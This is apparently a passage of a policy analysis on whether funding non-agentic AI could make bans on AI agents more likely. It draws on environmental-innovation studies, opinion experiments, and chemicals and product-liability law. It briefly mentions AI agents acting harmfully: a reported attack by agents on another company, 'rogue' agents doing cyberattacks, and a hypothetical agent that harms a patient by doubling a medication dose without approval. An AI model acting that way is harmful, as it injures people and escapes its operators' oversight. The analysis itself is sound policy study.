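Carrión-Flores and Innes found that emissions and environmental patents affected each other. When companies expected emissions to fall by 1%, environmental patents rose by about 0.5%. An average year of patents, in turn, reduced emissions by 3.8% in the long run.

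That 3.8% looks too low for the model behind it. About 72% of each year's emissions carry over into the next, so the effects of a steady flow of patents build up. The usual way to add them up is to divide the effect of one patent, 0.1034, by the 0.2826 that does not carry over. Average patents were 18.47 a year and average emissions were 39.47 in the study's units, which gives:

0.1034 ÷ 0.2826 × 18.47 ÷ 39.47 = 17%

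Dividing by 1.2826 instead gives 3.8%, which is apparently how the published figure arose. The 17% is for an industry that keeps patenting at the average rate, compared with one that never patents. Both figures are imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a patent runs from about a tenth of the estimate to nearly double it.

The study also simulated the effect of permanently tightening standards by 1%. Emissions eventually fell by a further 2.7%, but only 0.2 percentage points of that came from the extra patents that the tightening prompted. The feedback loop that Barrett described for the ozone treaty was therefore weak in these industries. If the same is true of AI, a mild first limit on agents might not prompt enough research to turn it into a ban, but research that a funder paid for in advance would be less likely to duplicate what the limit would have prompted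 anyway.

Larger and more concentrated industries produced fewer environmental patents. One possible reason, according to Carrión-Flores and Innes, is that dominant companies know a successful invention will lead to tighter standards. The few companies that lead in AI agents would have the same reason not to develop a non-agentic replacement, which strengthens the case for outside funding.

### Lower emissions without stricter rules

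The study infers from the fall in emissions that regulators tightened standards, on the grounds that companies will "surely not engage in costly emission abatement" unless they have to. It did not observe any regulator doing so.

But new technology can make cutting emissions profitable. A factory that learns to recycle its solvent buys less of it and emits less, even if the rules stay the same. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies also cut pollution when they fear new rules. If better technology made these voluntary cuts cheaper, emissions would fall and regulators would have less reason to act. The same data would then fit the theory that alternatives make restrictions *less* likely.

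Later versions of the study claim less about policy. *Environmental Innovation and Environmental Policy* (Innes and Carrion-Flores, 2005) concluded from data on 107 industries that environmental research "spurs the tightening of government environmental standards". The 2007 version still called innovation an important driver of American environmental policy. The summary of the published article, *Environmental innovation and environmental performance* (Carrion-Flores and Innes, 2010), instead calls it a driver of reductions in toxic emissions. The article extended the data to 2004 and again found that the feedback was small.

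The published wording is easier to defend. The equivalent result for AI would be that companies ran fewer dangerous agents once a good predictor was available, which would be welcome but would not be a restriction.

### Power station rules in countries that import the technology

Lovely and Popp (2011), in *Trade, technology, and the environment*, avoided this problem by recording when countries began to regulate sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power stations. They used patents to track the best available technology, and focused on countries that had not invented it. Reverse causation is less of a worry in those countries, because a small importer's future law is unlikely to have prompted inventions abroad.

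Economic integration gave these countries easier access to the technology, so they adopted regulations earlier. This is the most direct statistical support for the funder's argument, although trade can also spread rules in other ways, such as through pressure from trading partners.

The technology here is a scrubber, which removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke and lets the plant keep running. It is closer to a guardrail on an agent than to a replacement for one. So the finding suggests that good guardrails would lead to earlier laws requiring guardrails. It provides little evidence about a ban on agents, which would be more like a ban on coal.

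Lovely and Popp also found that countries regulated earlier when trade barriers protected their domestic producers, who could then pass the cost of regulation on to customers. Large countries could pass some of it on to foreign customers. Most AI developers face strong international competition, so they could pass on less of the cost.

### Cheap wind and solar power

Wind turbines and solar panels replace fossil fuels, which makes them a better comparison for non-agentic AI. In their essay *A New Strategy for Climate*, written after the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, Beinhocker and Farmer report that solar power had become 85% cheaper in ten years and wind power 47% cheaper. They argue that as clean technology gets cheaper, "the political space opens for more ambition". Their examples are Denmark, which wrote its net-zero target into law after its success with renewables, and Britain, which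 decided to ban sales of new fossil-fuel cars after 2030 as electric cars improved.

The British decision is especially relevant because it bans a product that millions of people still buy. But in 2023 the government delayed the ban from 2030 to 2035, and a later government restored the 2030 date for cars that run only on petrol or diesel, so politics clearly mattered as well as battery prices. These two examples were also hand-picked, so they have the same selection bias as the famous bans.

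Political scientists have a theory of how falling costs might lead to stricter policy. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) draws on work by Jonas Meckling and co-authors, who argue that governments can begin with subsidies, which meet less resistance than taxes or bans. The subsidised companies grow, then lobby to strengthen climate policies and against weakening them. They are like Yandle's bootleggers, except that the government helped to create them. Applied to AI, the theory is a reason to fund companies that will sell non-agentic products rather than fund research alone.

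Growth does not guarantee this protection. Solar prices fell sharply after 2011 as China expanded production, while countries such as Germany and Spain cut their support for clean energy or let it expire (Dugoua and Moscona, *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, 2025). In the United States, Congress passed large clean energy incentives in 2022 and cut back many of them in 2025 (*Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA*, 2026).

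Subsidy cuts are ambiguous evidence, since a cheap technology needs less help. Carbon prices are a better test because they make the harmful product more expensive, but they have mostly stayed low. Dugoua and Moscona say that political resistance has held them down. Beinhocker and Farmer cite a World Bank estimate that, after a decade of steep falls in the cost of wind and solar power, less than 4% of the emissions in carbon pricing schemes faced a price high enough to meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

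If green innovation reliably led to strict limits, carbon emissions should fall as green patents increase. A doctoral thesis by Asrafuzzaman (2024) found no such association. One possible reason is the rebound effect, in which people use more energy because efficiency has made it cheaper. The result does not support the view that innovation leads to stricter policy, but because the rebound effect could explain it, it does not show that innovation leaves policy unchanged either.

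### Governments that act because innovation is weak

Slow progress on alternatives might lead governments to act. *Environmental Policies and Innovation in Renewable Energy* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, covers 40 countries between 2000 and 2021. It measures how strict policy was with an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Green patents were 4% higher one year after a fairly typical tightening and 18% higher after five years.

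Bettarelli and colleagues suspected that these figures were too low. If countries tighten policy when their innovation is weak, strict policy and low patenting will often coincide, which hides some of the policy's benefit. They used the number of floods worldwide, combined with the length of each country's coastline, as an instrument for policy strictness. The estimated effect of policy on patents became larger, which they took as support for their suspicion.

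The support is indirect, because random errors in the policy index would also make the first estimates too low. The index also counts research subsidies as strict policy, though a government that subsidises research because there is too little of it isn't restricting anything. Still, the same reasoning could apply to restrictions. Ministers who see rapid progress on non-agentic AI might wait for customers to switch by themselves instead of restricting agents.

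The floods also provide some evidence for the crisis-driven view. They were a strong predictor of policy. After years with many floods, countries with long coastlines tended to tighten their rules more. Other worldwide events in the same years could explain part of this, because the model has no separate control for each year.

### How large an effect, and on what?

Taken at face value, the estimates from the 127 industries imply that a permanent 10% rise in innovation would cut emissions by between 0.4% (using the published 3.8%) and 1.7% (using the corrected 17%). If some of the fall in emissions happened without any new rule, the effect on policy was smaller.

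These are effects on industries that the EPA already regulated. A regulator with existing powers can respond to a small change in cost by tightening a limit slightly. Suppose that cutting pollution by one percentage point costs $1 million, the next point costs $2 million, the third $3 million and so on, while each point is worth $20 million to the public. The regulator should order a cut of 20%. If research makes every point 10% cheaper, the best cut becomes about 22%.

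In the threshold model, however, a small fall in cost leads to a first ban only if a government is already close to one. A first ban also requires a new law, whereas the EPA could often act under an existing one.

The studies are therefore better evidence about how strict a limit becomes than about whether one is adopted. In the earlier example, the 10% chance of a ban came from a 30% chance of some binding limit on agents and a one-in-three chance that the limit would become a ban. If doubling the research raised only the second chance, and by the same proportion as doubling patents cut emissions, the chance of a ban would rise from 10% to between 10.4% and 11.7%. This is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude, because emissions are not probabilities. But doubling is realistic in a field as small as non-agentic AI, where one large grant could be enough, whereas no single funder could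 have doubled American environmental patents.

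## Experiments on public support

Survey experiments can measure what voters think of a rule, which data on patents and emissions can't. Researchers describe the same problem to everyone, randomly vary the solution, and compare people's answers. The results are mixed for a funder. People more readily admit that a problem exists when they like the solution, but they are less willing to accept a costly solution when an easier one is available.

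### Denying a problem because of its solution

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others read about a free-market approach, such as new green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy.

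Liberals reacted similarly on gun control. When the proposed solution to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control played down how often the break-ins happen.

If the same is true of AI, people who would hate to give up agents have a motive to doubt that agents are dangerous. A non-agentic alternative could then raise H, the perceived harm, as well as lower the cost of a ban. Suppose a government estimates the harm at $35 billion a year, and an alternative cuts the cost of a ban from $100 billion to $40 billion. The ban would still cost slightly more than the estimated harm. But if the lower cost also leads ministers to raise their estimate to $50 billion, they will support the ban.

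The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and the headline result comes only from the Republicans among them. If 60 Republicans took part, half in each group, the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. Campbell and Kay wanted studies with larger samples.

The two climate policies differed in ideology as well as in how much they would hurt, which is a more serious problem for the funder. Many Republicans oppose regulation on principle. Even if non-agentic AI made a ban on agents painless, the ban would be regulation, so people who object to government control might still doubt that agents are dangerous.

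One attempt to repeat the result had mixed success. Brookfield (2016), in *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, told 50 students that 63% of injured undocumented workers had received little or no care and that 40% of undocumented workers had experienced wage theft. The students then read about either a strict or a lenient plan to legalise such workers and estimated both percentages. Economic conservatives who read the lenient plan, which they were expected to dislike, gave estimates for injured workers about 13 points lower than those who read the strict plan. Their estimates of wage theft did not differ. In a second study, with 243 people, conservatives who disliked a plan gave lower estimates of both percentages. But this is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who think a problem is small have less reason to support a plan for solving it.

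Across 76 American experiments on climate change, messages of all kinds shifted attitudes by an average of just 0.08 standard deviations. They shifted support for policies less than they shifted belief in climate change.

### Choosing an easier solution instead

In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein describe six experiments on whether a mild policy weakens support for a strong one. The strong policy was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a green default, under which electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first three studies, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the default, both or neither.

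| Study | Support for the tax when it was the only choice | Support when a default was also available |
|---|---|---|
| 1A (201 people) | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, same wording as 1A | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, stressing the tax's cost to households | 46% | 38% |
| 2, with the green energy default | 45% | 26% |
| 2, with a default for pension saving | 44% | 44% |

In Study 1A, support for the tax fell from 70.3% to 55%, although participants could choose both policies. The pension default did not reduce support, so a reluctance to choose two policies does not explain the drop. The drops in Study 1B were smaller and could be due to chance. Experts reacted similarly to other participants, with 76% of graduates of a public policy school supporting the tax when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the default first.

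Cost affected support even more than the default did. In Study 1B, telling people that the tax would raise the price of things like transport and heating cut support by 26 points. This is the most direct experimental evidence here for a premise of the funder's argument, that the public responds to the cost of a strict measure.

In the last study, support for the carbon tax was 70% when people considered the tax first and 60% when they considered the default first. Additional information removed this crowding out. Support was 72% among people who read that the default would have only a small effect because most emissions came from other sources, and 73% among those who read that the government could use the revenue from the tax to reduce other taxes.

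The green default competes with the tax because both are ways to cut emissions. Non-agentic AI would fill gaps left by a ban on agents, so it resembles the cuts to other taxes, which made the tax less painful. A guardrail on agents is much more like the default, because it is another way to reduce the danger.

Voters may miss this distinction. If they hear only that scientists have invented a safe kind of AI, they may conclude that nobody needs to ban the dangerous kind. LawZero could counter this by saying that its predictor does nothing about agents that other companies run without it. In the last study, the equivalent warning did not reduce support for the default, which stayed at about 80%, so LawZero might not lose support by giving it.

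Experiments on geoengineering (large-scale technical measures to counter climate change) also suggest that presentation matters. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, surveyed 1,500 people each in the United States and England. Some of them read about geoengineering as a supplement to limits on emissions. In an earlier report of the research, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (2012), Braman, Kahan and colleagues wrote that these people became slightly more concerned about climate change and that their views of the science were less polarised. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, disputes the finding on polarisation, arguing that the experiment started from a false premise. Greater concern about climate change also doesn't necessarily mean greater support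 for limits on emissions.

### Support for AI limits that cost something

Limits on AI are popular in polls that don't mention their drawbacks. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of Americans favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Two months later, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

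Support for AI bans is much weaker when voters have a milder option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It beat having no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one with no AI rules.

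These results resemble crowding out, but they probably exaggerate it. Voters had to pick one policy in each pair, whereas Hagmann and colleagues' participants could pick both. The data centre safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, so they offered more than safety. Still, many people who say they support a ban evidently prefer it only to doing nothing. Mandatory standards can also be restrictions, so the poll is worse news for funders who want a ban than for those who want licensing.

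The prospect of falling behind China seems to have a smaller effect. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but does not say how much the mention of China reduced support. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign pollster, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, even though the prompt made the pollster's concern obvious.

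Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But many do not feel strongly about it. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants compared pairs of proposed regulations whose features varied at random, including whether the aim was safety or innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, which matters if Western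 governments will restrict agents only together with China. It was also weaker among people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs, who probably resemble lawmakers more than the average voter does.

However, "innovation" is vague, and the experiment didn't ask people to choose between safety and a specific benefit, such as a cure for a parent's illness. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full analysis of the Future of Life Institute's survey, gives a better idea of which losses people would mind. When asked about autonomous AI that performs as well as human experts, 83% of people said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, 70% said economic growth was, and 60% said competing with other countries was.

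This order is encouraging for research on non-agentic AI, which is better suited to medicine than to competition between countries. Respondents were not asked whether they would be satisfied with cures from a non-autonomous system. They might be, since *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) concludes that people want AI to be capable and reliable but not to direct itself.

Making AI look more useful can also reduce support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. People may have wanted to keep the benefits, or they may have come to see AI as less harmful. Either way, when LawZero advertises medical discoveries by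 Scientist AI, it risks making people fonder of AI in general and less willing to restrict any of it, unless they can tell predictors from agents.

These polls may also overstate how much people will support restrictions later. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Someone who has never used an agent gives up nothing by supporting a ban. The essay also recommends letting people keep using existing AI systems, which would reduce the drawbacks of a restriction without any new research.

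### Testing a non-agentic alternative

None of these studies told people about a non-agentic alternative and then measured their support for a ban on agents. A survey could do so by randomly giving each participant one of four descriptions:

1. A ban on AI agents above a set level of capability, with a list of what people would lose, such as faster medical research and economic growth.
2. The same ban and the same losses, with the information that non-agentic AI would remain legal and could supply 60% of the lost benefits.
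3. The same ban and losses, with the information that people could keep using today's AI systems.
4. The same ban and losses, with the information that companies could instead install guardrails to block agents' most dangerous actions.

Participants would then choose between the ban and mandatory standards, and rate how dangerous they think agents are. Asking only whether they support a ban would be less useful, because two-thirds of Americans favoured a pause in 2025 and Congress has not passed one.

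If the funder's argument is right, more people should choose the ban after reading the second description than after the first. If they also rate agents as more dangerous, that would be evidence of solution aversion. The third description tests whether research on alternatives adds to support for the ban. If it raises support as much as the second, voters mainly want to keep what they already have. If support falls after the fourth description, that would mean guardrails draw support away from a ban.

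The descriptions should resemble what campaigners would say. The Future of Life Institute already promises "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education in its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. A participant who read only that phrase might imagine a friendlier agent, so researchers would have to explain that the system answers questions and does not act by itself.

If 21% choose the ban after the first description, as in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the survey would need about 1,100 people per description, or roughly 4,500 in all, to reliably detect a rise to 26%. At $10 per person, that would cost $45,000, a tiny fraction of LawZero's funding. Testing whether the alternative still helps when China keeps its agents would cost more, because researchers would have to tell half of each group about China and would need about four times as many people to detect a 5-point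 difference in the alternative's effect.

Researchers should also question the participants again a month later, after showing them an advertisement against the ban. AI companies would run such advertisements in a real campaign, and an effect that disappeared after one of them would be of little use to the funder. A separate survey of legislators' staff would also help, since they work for the people who would vote on the law and may know more about what agents can do.

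## Laws that tie a ban to an available alternative

Even if voters ignore an alternative, it can affect a ban because some laws require officials or judges to consider alternatives. These laws differ in who must produce evidence about alternatives and whether an unfinished one counts.

| Rule | What a good alternative changes | Who must produce the evidence | Does an unfinished alternative count? |
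|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law | Makes a ban easier to justify and an exemption harder to get | The regulator | Yes, if it will be ready when the ban takes effect |
| EU chemicals law | Can make it illegal to permit further use | The company that wants to keep using the chemical | No |
| Technology-based pollution standards | Tightens the limit for a whole industry | The regulator | Usually not |
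| US product liability | Helps an injured person win damages | The injured person | Only if the company could have used it when it sold the product |

### Chemicals law in the United States and Europe

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", so a substitute can't affect that finding. If the risk is unreasonable, the EPA must issue a rule, normally within two years. Section 6(c)(2)(C) directs the EPA, when writing that rule, to consider whether "technically and economically feasible alternatives" will be reasonably available when a ban takes effect. A ban can take effect up to five years after the rule, so a substitute still in development may count.

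The EPA has to consider alternatives when it decides whether to ban a chemical, but it can ban one that has none. It may also exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative, or any use whose loss would significantly disrupt the economy or national security. If a law on AI agents copied these exemptions, the armed forces could probably keep their agents no matter how good the alternative was.

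Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company needs authorisation to use a listed chemical after a set date. It is entitled to authorisation if it shows that the risk is adequately controlled, though some of the most dangerous chemicals can't qualify this way. Otherwise, Article 60(4) allows authorisation only if the benefits outweigh the risk and there are "no suitable alternative substances or technologies".

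In 2016 the European Commission authorised two lead-based pigments for uses that included yellow road markings, although one EU country had banned them in road markings 20 years earlier. Sweden sued, and in *Commission v Sweden* (2021) the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative exists. It found that the Commission had granted the authorisation while still unsure whether one existed. The court added that requiring alternatives to perform just as well would be unlawful, because companies would then rarely have to replace anything. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not keep an agent on the market just because a predictor did the job slightly worse.

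The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) excludes alternatives still in research and development, even at an advanced stage, so Scientist AI would not count today. If an alternative works in general but not for the applicant, the applicant can still get an authorisation by submitting a plan to switch.

Enforcement has been weaker than the law's wording suggests. The campaign group ChemSec complained in *How to find and analyse alternatives in the Authorisation Process* (2018) that companies had received authorisations even where alternatives existed. Sweden's court victory did not take the pigments off the market either. Cancelling the authorisation would have made the company an applicant awaiting a decision again, free to sell without the authorisation's limits on quantity. The court therefore left the authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision.

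Suppose there is a 10% chance that lawmakers will create a REACH-style list and put trading agents on it. Without an alternative, the regulator would authorise 80% of the agents because their benefits outweigh the risk, so each agent would have a 2% chance of being illegal. If an alternative worked for every applicant, the regulator would have to refuse them all, and the chance would rise to 10%. But if a guardrail adequately controlled the risk, companies would be entitled to authorisation whether or not an alternative existed, and the chance would fall to zero.

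### The asbestos ruling

In 1989 the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a heat-resistant fibre that causes cancer. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450–800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

Evidence about substitutes mattered greatly in the court's ruling on brakes. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the court said it might have upheld a ban for new vehicles if the EPA had considered milder measures first. Asbestos was harder to eliminate from replacement brakes, because engineers had designed the older braking systems around it. According to a study the EPA had commissioned, substitutes might be less safe, but the EPA never estimated whether worse brakes would kill more people than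 the asbestos. The court held that this omission made the ban unreasonable.

The EPA had also ignored the dangers of substitutes for asbestos pipe. The court considered a death caused by a substitute as serious as one caused by asbestos. Banning the pipe would save about three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128–227 million, and workers making the likely replacements would also be exposed to carcinogens. In a separate proceeding, the EPA had estimated that factories making one replacement, PVC, could cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year.

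For products with no substitute, the EPA argued that a ban would lead companies to invent one, and that the agency could grant waivers if they failed. The court agreed that bans can prompt innovation but said the EPA needed a stronger case to ban such products. The Montreal Protocol relied on much the same expectation, and companies did develop the substitutes. But a regulator who has to defend a rule in court may not be allowed to rely on that expectation.

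The ban failed partly because the evidence on substitutes was weak, but also because the EPA had not calculated what milder rules would achieve. The act at the time required the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, so the ban would probably have failed even with perfect substitutes. According to ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court later clarified that the ban still covered products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued it. The surviving part of the ban therefore required companies to give up almost nothing.

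Rothschild (2024) writes that after this defeat the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act, and many people came to believe the act had no practical force. Congress amended it in 2016. EDF (2015), an environmental group, had noted that the pending bill removed the "least burdensome" wording. In 2024 the EPA used the amended act to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave chlorine manufacturers at least five years to change their equipment.

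A regulator defending a ban on agents in court might likewise need evidence about the risks of the replacement. Agent developers could argue that predictors would help criminals plan attacks, or that users would turn predictors into agents. Research that answered these objections could help the ban survive, even if it had not helped persuade legislators to pass it.

### Standards based on the best technology

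Some pollution laws set limits according to what the best technology can achieve. The US Clean Water Act bases many of its limits on the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA sets these limits by estimating how little pollution an industry would release if it used that technology, but each factory can choose how to meet them. For toxic air pollution from existing plants, the Clean Air Act usually requires a limit at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%. If 12 plants in an industry of 100 have excellent filters, the other 88 may therefore have to cut their emissions.

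Regulators can sometimes demand more than existing technology can deliver. In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit quoted a 1972 ruling that safety standards may require "the development of new technology".

A standard of this kind for AI would probably do more to spread guardrails than to replace agents. If a few companies showed that a guardrail worked at a reasonable price, a regulator could require the others to match its performance. But these standards generally assume that the regulated activity will continue. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not base limits for coal plants on a shift to gas, wind and solar power. An AI regulator that based its limits on a shift from agents to predictors might face the same objection.

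### Safer designs in product liability

American courts also consider alternatives after a product has hurt someone. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe".

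*Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) found that in the overwhelming majority of states, plaintiffs must offer plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design to get their claim to a jury. Twerski and Henderson drafted section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, which sets out this requirement, so they had an interest in finding that courts agreed with it. But in California, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a plaintiff need not show a safer design if everyday experience is enough to conclude that the product violated minimum safety assumptions.

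Courts compare versions of a product but refuse to condemn whole categories of products. Twerski and Henderson give the example of alcoholic drinks, which would be safer without alcohol but useless to the people who buy them. They also cite a New York case claiming that cigarette makers should have sold "light" cigarettes instead of regular ones. The court dismissed the claim because light cigarettes were not a substitute. A claim against an agent developer could therefore depend on whether the court sees a predictor as a safer version of the agent or as a different product.

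### What AI law contains so far

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whether or not an alternative exists. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must take account of the generally acknowledged "state of the art" and reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. This requirement resembles a technology-based standard, because developers will have to do more as safety methods improve. But it governs how they build a system and does not require them to consider whether a less autonomous one could replace it.

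The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can win by showing that a product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, without proposing another design. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A good non-agentic predictor might influence what people expect of an agent, but its existence would not be enough to win a case.

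Two California laws from 2025 do not require developers to consider alternatives either. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

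The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write an alternatives test into federal AI law. It copies the core of section 2(b) almost word for word. A plaintiff would not have to show an alternative if a design was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts could also issue injunctions, which might force a developer to stop selling an agent. The bill covers systems that make predictions as well as those that act, so LawZero could be sued under it too. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for harms that include cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

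For now, plaintiffs rely mostly on ordinary product liability, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claimed that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that the court treated the app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court allowed claims about defective features, such as missing age checks, as distinct from claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed, which helps explain why the two reports differ. The case settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

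Most courts have looked at AI designs one feature at a time, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). This approach makes it easier to argue that an agent should have had an approval step than that it should not have been an agent.

### A patient sues an agent's developer

A clinic might use an AI agent that reads patients' test results and changes their blood thinner doses without asking anyone. If the agent doubled a patient's dose by mistake and caused a serious bleed, the patient could sue the developer in a state that follows section 2(b). The patient would argue that the clinic could instead have used a predictor that estimated the risk of each dose and left a pharmacist to choose.

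According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the patient must show that the developer could have used the alternative and that it is safer, economically feasible and practical. The patient must also prove that it would have prevented or reduced this particular injury.

A court might judge whether the alternative was worth its cost by using Judge Learned Hand's formula, which *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI agents. Under the formula, a company is at fault if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the agent makes a million dose changes a year and causes ten serious injuries, with an average loss of $2 million. Using the predictor and a pharmacist instead would reduce the injuries to two, preventing $16 million of harm a year. If the pharmacist spends three minutes checking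 each change and costs $80 an hour, the checks cost $4 million a year, so the patient has a strong case.

The developer might reply that the agent is more useful because it acts at once. If waiting for a pharmacist would seriously injure seven other patients a year, the alternative would prevent only one injury on balance. That benefit, worth $2 million, would no longer justify the $4 million, so the claim would fail. An agent that has to stop a cyberattack within seconds would be even easier to defend.

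Timing could also defeat the claim. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which discusses defamation by language models, says a design is not defective if no better one was available when the developer designed the product. So the patient could not cite Scientist AI as the better design if LawZero had not finished it by then. But the patient may not need it, because the developer could have let the same language model recommend doses without giving it the power to change them. Research on Scientist AI would strengthen the claim only if recommendations from an ordinary model were too unreliable.

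The developer could also argue that the predictor, like the light cigarettes, is a different product, because clinics bought the agent to save pharmacists' time. The patient could respond by citing Boddy and Joseph, who treat a system's degree of agency as a design choice and propose "agency sliders", controls that would reduce a model's independence or persistence while leaving it otherwise the same. A court could see an agent with lower settings as a version of the same product. But the sliders are still a proposal, so the patient would need an expert to persuade the court that they would have worked.

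Even if the predictor passes these tests, a busy pharmacist might still have approved the wrong dose, in which case the alternative would not have prevented the injury.

The patient's lawyers would probably point to a filter that blocks any sudden doubling of a dose, rather than to a new kind of AI. They need only one reasonable alternative, and the filter would be cheaper and easier to explain. *Operational Agency* suggests alternatives that include content filters, human oversight and limits on creating further agents. The lawsuits over ChatGPT also emphasise missing safeguards, as does California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company. If such cases succeed, they will mainly encourage companies to add guardrails to their agents.

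A victory for the patient would also lead to damages rather than a ban. The developer could pay them and keep selling the agent if it were profitable enough. Still, companies might prefer to sell systems that only advise, because those would be easier to defend in court. Defendants already argue that the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover chatbot responses, and this defence fits a predictor's answer better than an agent's decision to change a dose. The defence has limits even for on-screen text. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube by distinguishing a platform's design from its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

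### Writing an alternatives test for agents

Legislators could adapt REACH's approach and let companies use agents for a listed task only if no non-agentic system can do it adequately. Each improvement in non-agentic AI could then extend the restriction to more tasks without another vote. But until good alternatives existed, the clause would allow agents, as the "critical use" exemptions allowed methyl bromide. Campaigners who expect non-agentic AI to remain weak should therefore prefer a ban without this clause.

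The effect of such a law would depend as much on its wording as on the technology. If regulators had to prove that an alternative was suitable, they would depend on information held by the companies selling agents. REACH avoids this by making the applicant prove that no suitable alternative exists. Legislators would also have to decide how much worse than an agent an alternative could be and still count as suitable, since a predictor that needs a person to approve each step will nearly always be slower.

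American law on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, gave companies a reason to keep looking for substitutes. Congress banned the manufacture of PCBs from 1979 but let companies apply for exemptions lasting no more than a year. The EPA could grant one only if it found that the use posed no unreasonable risk and that there had been "good faith efforts" to develop a substitute. A similar condition in a ban on AI agents would give the leading agent developers a reason to work on non-agentic AI, because they could lose their exemption if they stopped trying.

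## Technical evidence: how much of the work of agents non-agentic systems could do

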